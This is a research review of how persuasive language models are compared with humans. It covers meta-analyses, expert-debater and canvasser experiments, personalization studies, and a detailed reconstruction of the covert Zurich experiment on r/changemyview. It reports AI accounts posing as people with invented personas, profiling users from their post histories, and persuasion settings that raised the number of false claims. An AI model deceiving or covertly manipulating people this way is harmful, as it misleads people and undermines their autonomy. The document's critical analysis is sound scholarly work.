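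To combine results on different scales, the researchers converted each into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. For example, participants in the GPT-4 debates ended up 0.36 points closer to their opponent's position when the opponent was personalized GPT-4 than when it was a human. With a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, that is a *g* of roughly 0.3. The average *g* across all 12 comparisons was 0.02 in favor of the models, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

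The average is near zero largely because models were more persuasive in some circumstances and people in others. The researchers estimate that 76 percent of the variation in results came from real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. The model, the topic, and whether participants held a conversation or read a single message each explained little of that real variation separately, but together they accounted for 82 percent of it. Models did better in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics.

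The combined result is fragile. It estimates six quantities from 12 data points, and it implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The effect of the model is also hard to separate from the effects of format and topic. All the tests of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 used single messages, and all the tests of Claude used conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. The researchers warn that their analysis may fit this set of studies too closely to hold for others.

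Pooling studies is also a problem when the technology improves between them. Suppose four studies of a 2022 model find it slightly less persuasive than people, with a *g* of −0.1, and four equally large studies of a 2025 model find a *g* of +0.3. The average is +0.1, which is wrong for both models. If a ninth study finds +0.5 for a newer model, the average rises only to about +0.14. More studies would make the estimate more precise but no better as a guide to the model people can use today.

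In the meta-analysis, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 account for five of the 12 comparisons and 40 percent of the participants. Two of those five measured how effective readers thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers added the studies by date, the running average started below zero and rose to slightly above it. They caution that later studies also used more conversations, so better models may not explain the rise. The meta-analysis is a good argument against the claim that language models in general out-persuade people, but it provides little evidence about whether the best model of a given year does.

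### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Skilled debaters could match a leading model of 2024. *This House Debates AI* reports on 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in the Zurich experiment, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. Llama won 51.2 percent of its debates and ranked sixth of the 21 competitors. However, the judges assessed debating quality, and a debater can win on quality without changing anyone's opinion.

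Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger test of expert persuaders, with four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers first titled their paper *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* and later changed it to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They work at universities and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also funded the study.

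In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for up to ten turns, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The persuader was either one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or a person from one of the groups in the table. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. Effects are in percentage points relative to the control group.

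| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Prolific users | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
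| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 Prolific users who had competed over three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted on which proposals everyone would argue for. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations at work. Every group except the random Prolific users competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Skill and preparation helped, since the debaters had almost twice the effect of random participants, but the models beat every group by a statistically significant margin.

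Even the best individual persuaders showed no clear advantage over the models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each person in the first two experiments, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the models. This method pulls extreme scores toward the average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three people scored significantly above the models, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

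### Coaching and the speed of typing

Persuaders might improve by studying the AI that beat them, as strong chess players did by studying chess programs. The coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI, read the researchers' instructions to it, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. It also showed them what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, the debaters wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

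Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies made far more difference. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the models averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second. In one condition, the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and the models did about as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, it is unclear from this test which mattered more.

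The researchers think the models win by presenting more information. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the restriction and about 12 with it. Across all the groups of people and models, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in average persuasiveness. Accuracy seemed to matter less than quantity, because false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the partner had made things up.

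Schoenegger and colleagues had attributed part of Claude's success in the quiz to emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "definitely". That explanation does not fit the newer results, in which the models used fewer such words than people did. The amount of information the models gave fits better, though the evidence for this is correlational, except for the speed restriction.

The chat software probably exaggerated the difference. To stop people from using a chatbot, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared paragraph. The canvassers also had to write, although they normally talk to people. The study does not test speech, or persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

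### What the newer result means for the earlier ones

The GPT-4 debates did not settle whether the model had beaten people only because they were unprepared amateurs. The 2026 experiments show that models can beat prepared, well-paid experts in typed conversations with strangers, though not that GPT-4 could have done so in early 2024. GPT-4o, which the Zurich team used, was one of the six models tested, but the main results average it with newer ones. The models were also told to argue with information, which earlier research had found to work best.

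The speed test helps reconcile the earlier results. In both Bai and colleagues' experiment and the one with consultants, readers saw one message of a fixed length, which removed most of the advantage a model gets from writing quickly. In both, the models and people were roughly equal when the human writers agreed with what they wrote. GPT-4's advantage in the debates is harder to explain by speed, because Salvi and colleagues limited it to one or two sentences per round. Something other than the volume of text must have helped it, unless the estimated advantage was partly luck.

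### Donations and the effect months later

People can report a new opinion on a survey without being willing to act on it, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and asked how much of it they would donate to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm, which had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023, competed against Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told the model to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

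The money was real, but participants had just received it from the researchers and could lose no more than a pound. Persuading someone to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account is harder, and the experiment does not show whether models or humans would be better at it.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among 2,782 people from the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. Those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more of it than those who had talked to a canvasser.

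## Does knowing personal facts make a model more persuasive?

The corrected analysis of the GPT-4 debates does not establish whether the personal facts helped at all. Other researchers have since tested this on far more people. Three experiments with GPT-4 found no clear benefit, and the largest study so far found a benefit of less than half a percentage point.

### One message, with and without the facts

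*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) is the closest test of the claim, and also used GPT-4 and a similar set of facts. Hackenburg and Margetts asked 8,587 Americans on Prolific for ten details that a campaign might find in a voter database, such as age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote arguments of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. For most participants, it received between one and nine of the facts and was told to use them but never mention them. A second group read generic messages written without any facts, and a third read messages fitted to false facts. A control group read nothing.

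The generic messages raised agreement by 6.20 percentage points over the control group, the personalized ones by 4.83 and the wrongly personalized ones by 3.12. The gap between generic and personalized messages was not significant (P = 0.23). That P-value implies an interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the effect of personalization, so a large benefit is unlikely. Giving GPT-4 more personal facts did not clearly help either.

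The results varied considerably by issue. On sanctions against China, generic messages moved people by 11.94 points and personalized ones by 7.29. Generic messages also did significantly better on support for NATO. On digital privacy, personalized messages moved people more, by 8.02 points to 6.37, but the difference was not significant. Neither kind had much effect on support for renewable energy, which nearly everyone already favored.

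Knowing more about a reader could lead a model to write a worse message. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may write for a stereotype, so that a Democrat gets arguments meant for an average Democrat and finds them off-putting. Or the best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone, in which case tailoring it to the reader makes it weaker.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result in two experiments in May 2024. One, on immigration, had 1,862 participants, and the other, on teachers' political views in the classroom, had 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their demographic details and politics. Two other groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4, but it had the personal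 details in both, so only the comparison between the single messages isolates the effect of personalization.

Most treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the generic and personalized messages were about equally persuasive. The researchers calculate that they could have reliably detected a difference of about 1.5 points, but they could have missed a smaller benefit from personalization.

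They also checked how GPT-4 had used the personal facts. Software converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar texts were close together. The personalized messages formed a separate cluster from the generic ones. But when GPT-4o summarized each text's main argument in one sentence, the clusters largely overlapped. GPT-4 had apparently kept the same arguments and changed how it presented them. Salvi and colleagues had guessed that personal facts help by changing which issues a model raises. If so, tailoring the presentation alone could not be expected to make messages much more persuasive.

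### Ads matched to personality

Two studies from early 2024 did find gains from personalization, with older models and a different method. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total. In the first two, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants said which ad in each pair they found more effective, then took a personality test.

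More extraverted people tended to prefer the ad for extraverts. In the larger of the two experiments, with 471 participants, each additional standard deviation of extraversion was associated with a preference for that ad 0.29 standard deviations stronger. The researchers found smaller effects for openness and conscientiousness, and none for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no significant difference.

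Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had British participants rate political ads from Facebook for persuasiveness. They gave higher ratings to ads that suited their own level of openness to experience, which covers curiosity and a taste for novelty. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. The benefit of matching was not quite statistically significant with GPT-3 (P = 0.057). It was significant with ChatGPT, but less than half as large as with the original ads.

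Simchon and colleagues estimate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people. They count people as persuaded if they rate the ad above the midpoint of the scale, but people can call an ad persuasive without changing their own opinion. The researchers defend the measure with a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That makes the ratings informative, but a poor substitute for measuring whether people changed their minds.

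The comparison in these two studies also favored personalization, because an introvert who prefers an ad for introverts to an ad for extraverts might have liked an ordinary ad just as much. Teeny and Matz, who both worked on the iPhone study, had warned against treating the GPT-4 result as conclusive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that the result did not show that AI personalization is ineffective, and said they expected other experiments to find benefits.

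### The largest test

A much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It comprised three experiments with 19 models and 707 political statements. The reported 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people, many of whom took part more than once. All were British adults from Prolific. Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100, explained the rating in writing, chatted with a model for up to ten turns and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

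Because the researchers randomized several features of the models, they could compare the effects in the same units.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal facts | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
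| Picking the most promising of several replies, open models | +2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| The same, commercial models | +0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |

The estimate for personal facts combines several methods. In the first experiment, the model received the participant's initial rating and written reasons. In the later experiments, the researchers added nine further facts, such as age, ideology and party, and used the information to train models or to choose among their replies. Every test estimated an effect below 1 point, although the intervals for some of the smaller tests extended to about 2. The average effect of a conversation without personalization was 8.5 points, so the facts made the models about 5 percent more persuasive.

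The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computation used in its initial training. Larger models were more persuasive when the team gave them all the same later training. Among commercial models, which companies refine in different and undisclosed ways, the results were too uncertain to establish a relationship between size and persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o in the table were probably the same size, so the 3.50-point difference between them seems to come from a change OpenAI made in the later training.

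The team tried two kinds of extra training for persuasion. The first taught models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations and had no clear effect. For the second, the team trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the separate model chose one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from 5.9 points to 9.0. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored about 8.6 without this method.

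The changes compared in the table take different amounts of effort. Ten times the computing power can be very expensive, while anyone can tell a model to supply facts and evidence. That instruction produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling stories worked no better than the simple instruction, and appealing to the person's moral values or drawing out their views before arguing worked worse. The last two strategies adapt the argument to the listener, so their poor results are also some evidence against personalization, at least as these models carried it out.

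### Why the more persuasive models were less accurate

To check the models' accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract all 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. They also hired two professional fact-checkers to rate 198 messages, and the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84.

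That is close agreement, but the sample came from a single model. A high correlation also shows only that the program and the professionals ranked messages similarly, and a program that consistently rated accuracy too high could achieve the same correlation. The comparisons between settings are therefore more trustworthy than the overall finding that 81 percent of claims were accurate.

The settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

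- Under the instruction to supply facts, 62 percent of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.
- That version also made about 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims than its predecessor.
- Choosing among several replies lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 points.

The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the combination of model, training and instructions. These moved people by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all the conversations they considered. But the models made an average of 22.5 claims in each, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all the conversations. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

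The false claims do not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to supply facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. But the researchers also found no sign, across all the settings, that more inaccurate claims meant more persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce two dozen facts runs out of those it can state reliably and adds less reliable ones. Training on persuasive conversations made the open models 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive, so accuracy and persuasiveness do not always conflict.

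### Messages fitted to the wrong person

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations, whereas the studies so far asked participants for their opinions. Each participant saw six short social media posts from cancer charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among them. GPT-4.5 had written three of the posts and people the other three. In each set of three, one post was suited to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, one was generic, and one was suited to the opposite sort of person. For an older, religious, right-leaning man, the third post would be an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

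In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalized posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalized posts received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus and generic posts received 11.1 percent, a significant difference worth about a quarter of a cent. The researchers think personalization worked better the second time because the human writers wrote for people like themselves. In the first experiment, students and researchers with training in behavioral science had written for every group.

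That explanation cannot apply to GPT-4.5, because its posts were the same in both experiments. Readers did not rate its personalized posts significantly more persuasive than its generic ones in either experiment. The gain in donations is for human and AI posts combined, and the data do not show whether it was larger for one than the other, so the second experiment is weak evidence that personal facts help a model.

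The evidence that using wrong personal facts makes messages less persuasive is more consistent. In both experiments, readers found GPT-4.5's mismatched posts less persuasive than its generic ones and liked them less often. The effect on donations was less clear, since mismatched posts raised almost exactly as much as generic ones in the second experiment. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages tailored to false facts had half the effect of generic messages, a significant difference.

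Both teams supplied deliberately wrong facts, whereas a persuader who guesses will get some right. Even so, bad guesses could apparently reduce persuasiveness by more than good ones are likely to increase it. The Zurich team used guessed personal facts, and its personalized comments on CMV did about as well as its generic ones.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, the personalized messages were 1.7 points more persuasive than the wrongly personalized ones and 1.4 points less persuasive than the generic ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the choice of comparison can determine whether the same messages appear to succeed or fail. The personality studies mostly compared messages that matched the reader's personality with messages that didn't. A campaign deciding whether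 to buy personal data needs to know whether personalized messages are more persuasive than a good generic one.

The format may matter too. A model has only one chance to use what it knows in a single message, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that personalization might be more useful in conversation. The *Science* study tested conversations and still found only a small benefit. However, its models could write at length, and a model that offers 20 arguments will probably include one the listener cares about, even without knowing who they are. The models could also learn about participants from their replies, whether or not they had been given personal facts in advance. In the GPT-4 debates, the model had only one or two sentences per round, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

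Differences in the facts supplied explain less of the variation in results. Salvi and colleagues supplied six demographic facts, and Hackenburg and Margetts gave the same model a similar but longer list without finding a benefit. The *Science* study went further and supplied people's own reasons for their opinions. Personality might be more useful than any of these, but the evidence for that comes largely from people's ratings of ads.

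The remaining explanation is chance. Salvi and colleagues ran 50 debates per condition, so they could compare only 150 debates in which GPT-4 had the personal facts with 150 in which it didn't. Individual changes of opinion varied so much that the margin of error for a comparison of that size is about 0.27 points on the five-point scale. A benefit like the one in the *Science* study would be about 0.02 points on that scale. If the true benefit was that small, the debates could have produced a statistically significant result only by greatly overestimating it.

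## How the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview was run and what it reported

Participants in the experiments described so far had signed up for research. The University of Zurich team wanted to know whether language models would also persuade people who were arguing for their own reasons and did not know they were being tested. In its extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team argued that experiments on paid participants had left this unclear.

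The researchers gave the same reason when CMV users later asked why nobody had told them. They wrote on Reddit that experiments with consent "can't simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts", as people would be if they met a real propagandist. The Washington Post quoted this reply in Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

CMV suited the experiment because deltas publicly show which comments changed someone's view, but the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. In a message to the moderators, the researchers admitted that they had broken this rule and said the subject was too important to leave unstudied. The CMV Mod Team (2025) reproduced the message in *META*, the post in which it told users about the experiment.

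The researchers have stayed anonymous and dropped their plans to publish, so their abstract, which has two pages of text and four figures, is the only detailed account of the results. They closed public access to it within days of the moderators' announcement, but Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy.

### From a new post to an AI comment

The team illustrated its procedure with a post by someone who thought that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than other teachers. When a post like this appeared, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first checked whether a person could answer it using only knowledge from before 2024, because the training data of at least one of the models ended in December 2023. Claude could search the web through Perplexity AI for this check. The check allows the post about teachers' pay but would exclude one about the result of the November 2024 US election.

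The filter probably removed many of the most topical discussions. Logan MacGregor, an r/changemyview moderator, told the podcast Community Signal that the experiment overlapped with the US election season, when users posted many views about candidates and issues.

The team then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the title and text of the post.
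- **Personalized:** they also received guesses about the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- **Community-aligned:** the reply came from a model trained to write like successful CMV commenters.

The researchers grouped posts by topic and reading difficulty, then randomized within each group so that chance would not give one condition more of the easy topics. They used text-clustering software to identify topics and the Flesch score, a formula based on the length of words and sentences, to measure reading difficulty.

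In the personalized condition, another language model read up to 100 of the poster's most recent posts and comments. The technology news site 404 Media printed the instructions in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The model looked for clues such as mentions of college or retirement, regional slang, and the political forums the person visited. It then chose an age bracket, a gender, an ethnicity and a political orientation from short lists, and named a city or country, with the option to answer "unknown" for any of these. The instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

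The team generated 16 candidate replies to each post. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalized replies, though the abstract does not give each model's share. For the community-aligned replies, the team used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned (trained further) on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment. The planned writing instructions, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, forbade lies about facts and real events but let the models invent a persona with past experiences.

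A language model then judged the 16 candidates in a knockout tournament, comparing them in pairs and keeping the better one each time until one remained, which takes 15 comparisons. For the 1,061 posts in the abstract, the models would have written almost 17,000 drafts, of which the team posted about one in 16.

The experiment therefore measured how persuasive a whole system was, including its selection of replies, and cannot show how persuasive any one model would have been alone. Choosing among several replies made models more persuasive in the large study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, where the judge was trained on real conversations. The Zurich abstract does not identify the judging model or describe how it chose between replies.

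A researcher read every comment before it appeared on Reddit, to catch harmful or unethical content. The team told the moderators that it had not written any of the comments. In 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025), the researchers say that a person posted each comment, so they object to the word "bots". The abstract calls the accounts "semi-automated", which seems fair, since the models wrote the arguments and the researchers decided whether to post them.

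The last step was a random delay, usually close to 15 minutes and always between 10 minutes and three hours. The delay was long enough for a person to have typed a reply, but short enough that the comment still came early in most discussions. Earlier research on CMV had found that the first challengers win the most deltas. The team reported that its results held when it accounted for the time between a post and each comment.

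### The accounts and what they posted

The researchers set up 34 Reddit accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit's automatic spam filters shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their comments from other users. According to Ho, the researchers said the other 13 averaged about 10 to 15 comments a day. This must be the combined total, because 15 comments a day for four months comes to about 1,800, close to the number in news reports for the whole experiment. The researchers called this volume negligible compared with the roughly 7,000 comments CMV receives each day. It amounts to about one comment in every 500 to 700.

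The comments were much longer than the one or two sentences GPT-4 wrote per round in the controlled debates. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed an archive that the moderators released with Reddit's permission and found a median length of 226 words. A language model labeled the arguments in each comment, marking 93 percent of the comments as containing disagreement or correction, 73 percent as containing some concession or agreement, and 75 percent as referring to an outside source, such as a law or a study.

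### How often the comments earned a delta

The main result is the share of comments in each condition that earned a delta. The table uses the more precise values from the abstract's charts.

| Comments | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of the human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 6.7 |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 6.2 |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 3.3 |
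| Human | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | 1 |

In the text of the abstract, the team rounds these shares to 0.18, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.03, and says that the AI comments did "between three and six times" as well as human ones. Dividing the rounded figures gives multiples of 6, 5.7 and 3. These are lower than the multiples in the table because rounding the human share up from 2.7 percent to 3 percent slightly overstates it.

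The intervals are wide. If the human share was exactly 2.7 percent, the interval for personalized comments runs from about 5 to 9 times that share, and the interval for community-aligned comments from about 2 to 5 times. Even the lowest of these figures is a clear advantage over the average human comment. The personalized comments did 15.3 percentage points better than the human ones, though 82 of every 100 still earned no delta.

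Personalization made little visible difference. The team did not report how many posts were in each condition, but the widths of the intervals fit three groups of about 160 posts each. At that size, the 1.2-point gap between personalized and generic comments has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from using the guessed traits.

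The community-aligned comments did about 8 points worse than the generic ones, with a margin of error of about 7, even though the model that wrote them had been trained on comments that had worked on the forum. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no clear gain from training models to imitate persuasive conversations. But in the Zurich experiment, the generic comments came from three models and the community-aligned ones from GPT-4o alone, so either the extra training or the difference in models could explain the gap.

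### How the team counted human successes

To calculate the human share, the team counted only direct replies to the original post, since CMV's rules require these to challenge or question the poster's view. A direct reply counted as a success if anyone awarded a delta anywhere in the discussion below it.

In the example about teachers' pay, one commenter accused the poster of applying free-market thinking to a public good. The poster rejected this. A later reply in the same thread suggested paying all teachers more, and the poster awarded that reply a delta. The team's rule counts the opening comment as a success even though it had not persuaded anyone by itself. This makes the human share higher than if only deltas awarded directly to opening comments counted, so on this point the method favored people. The abstract does not state whether AI comments also received credit for deltas awarded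 to later replies.

The team also reported that the AI comments' advantage was consistent across topics and levels of readability. It gave no figures for these checks or for the one that accounted for timing.

### Ranking the models among individual users

The average for all human comments includes many by people who commented only once, so the researchers also compared the AI comments with those of regular users. They took everyone who had posted at least 30 comments on CMV in the year before the experiment and calculated the share of each person's comments that had earned a delta. They called people in this group experts if they had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

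| AI comments | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 88.9 | 75.4 |

The personalized comments had a higher success rate than about 99% of regular users and 98% of experts. The abstract drops the decimals, which is why some reports put the generic comments in the 98th percentile instead of the 99th. Someone who had posted exactly 30 comments would have needed deltas for six of them to beat both the personalized and the generic comments, and for three to beat the community-aligned ones.

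These human figures come from the year before the experiment, so the comparison depends on CMV users having awarded deltas about as readily in both periods. The team found no significant difference between the overall rates in the two periods (P = 0.10). It also reported that the rankings changed little when it required more or fewer than 30 comments or deltas.

The percentiles are a more demanding test than a comparison with the average. The community-aligned comments earned deltas more than three times as often as the average human comment, yet a quarter of the experts did better. The researchers wrote that the ranks of the personalized comments were approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI. A count of deltas on one forum, where people also award them for small concessions, is weak support for such a large conclusion.

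### Did anyone notice?

The researchers wrote that CMV users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. They took this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities, and urged platforms to develop better ways to detect them. The comments had earned more than 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, by the time the team wrote the abstract.

Before he became a moderator, MacGregor kept encountering one of the accounts in discussions he had joined. He told Community Signal that he had recognized it as a bot and at first suspected it was part of a foreign government's disinformation campaign, though its comments made little sense as propaganda. He did not report it, which he later regretted.

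His account doesn't contradict the researchers' claim, which is about what users said, not what they thought. CMV's rules may also have kept users from voicing suspicions. When the moderators announced the experiment, they expected users to worry that discussing fake accounts would break Rule 3, and assured them that they could discuss the ones named in the post. Someone who suspected a commenter during the experiment had no such assurance. The absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the comments fooled everyone. Reddit's filters had also caught most of the accounts within two weeks, whatever gave them away.

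### Why the published totals differ

Reports about the experiment give several different totals, and they often appear side by side as if they described the same set of comments.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,061 posts | CMV posts that the AI accounts answered | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
| 478 posts | The posts the team analyzed, after discarding those that had since disappeared | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
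| 1,783 comments | All comments by the AI accounts | 404 Media |
| 137 deltas | All deltas the comments had earned, according to the researchers | 404 Media |
| 1,532 comments | AI comments in the released archive, from 33 accounts | Jaidka and Ahmed |

Of the 1,061 posts, 583 (55 percent) had been deleted by the time of the analysis. The team did not explain who had deleted them or why so many were deleted.

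The reported success rates cover only the 478 analyzed posts, while the delta count covers all 1,783 comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives both the total of 137 deltas and the rates of 18 and 17 percent. That total is 7.7 percent of all comments, lower than the rate for any of the three conditions. If the three conditions were about equally large, the comments on the analyzed posts earned roughly 70 deltas, a rate of 15 percent. The remaining 1,300 or so comments would then have earned about 67, a rate of 5 percent.

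Some difference of this kind is to be expected, because nobody could award a delta to a comment that Reddit had hidden, and a poster who soon deletes a post has little time to award one. The 7.7 percent figure is therefore not a corrected success rate, although discarding the deleted posts may have raised the rates in the abstract.

The total of 137 deltas is plausible. Jaidka and Ahmed cite public reports of 6 to 12 deltas per account, which would give 13 accounts a total of 78 to 156.

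The archive does not match the other totals. It covers 1,515 discussions, 454 more than the abstract. A few took place outside CMV, since the archive includes comments from five Reddit forums. The abstract describes the experiment as "still ongoing", so the accounts may have kept commenting after the team counted its posts, but that probably does not explain all 454 extra discussions. At 15 comments a day, the accounts would have needed a month to add that many, yet the abstract already covers part of March and the researchers told the moderators on 17 March that the experiment was over. The abstract may leave out posts answered only by accounts that Reddit had hidden, but the team did not say so.

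The archive also has 251 fewer comments than the press total. It may lack some of the hundreds of AI comments that, according to 404 Media, disappeared from Reddit overnight after the moderators' announcement. The missing comments could also be follow-up replies, because the archive has only 17 more comments than discussions. But MacGregor attributes about 1,700 comments to the 13 surviving accounts alone, which is more than the archive holds for 33 accounts.

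Nobody outside the team seems to have counted the 1,783 comments. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1043* (2025), an entry in a public catalog of harm involving AI, repeats the figure as approximate and notes that it relies on press reports and the moderators' disclosures. Outsiders also cannot use the archive to check the three success rates, because it does not identify the condition or model behind each comment.

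## What the Zurich figures can and cannot show

The Zurich team randomized only the AI comments, so the claim that they were three to six times as persuasive as human ones depends on a comparison with whatever CMV users chose to write. A direct test would have randomly assigned some posts to human writers, had them comment after the same delay as the AI, and counted every post at the end. In the team's comparison, the AI and human comments differed in several ways besides who wrote them.

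### Posts that disappeared

Of the 1,061 posts that the AI accounts answered, the team discarded 583 because someone had deleted them before the analysis. The political scientist Kevin Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, calls this "classic post-treatment bias", which means selecting data by something that the treatment may have affected. Posters may be more likely to delete a discussion if they dislike the replies than if they have publicly changed their minds. Posters who never return to answer challengers break CMV's rules and cannot award deltas, so if moderators removed many of their posts, deltas would be more common among those that remained. Both kinds of deletion would make the AI comments look more persuasive than they were.

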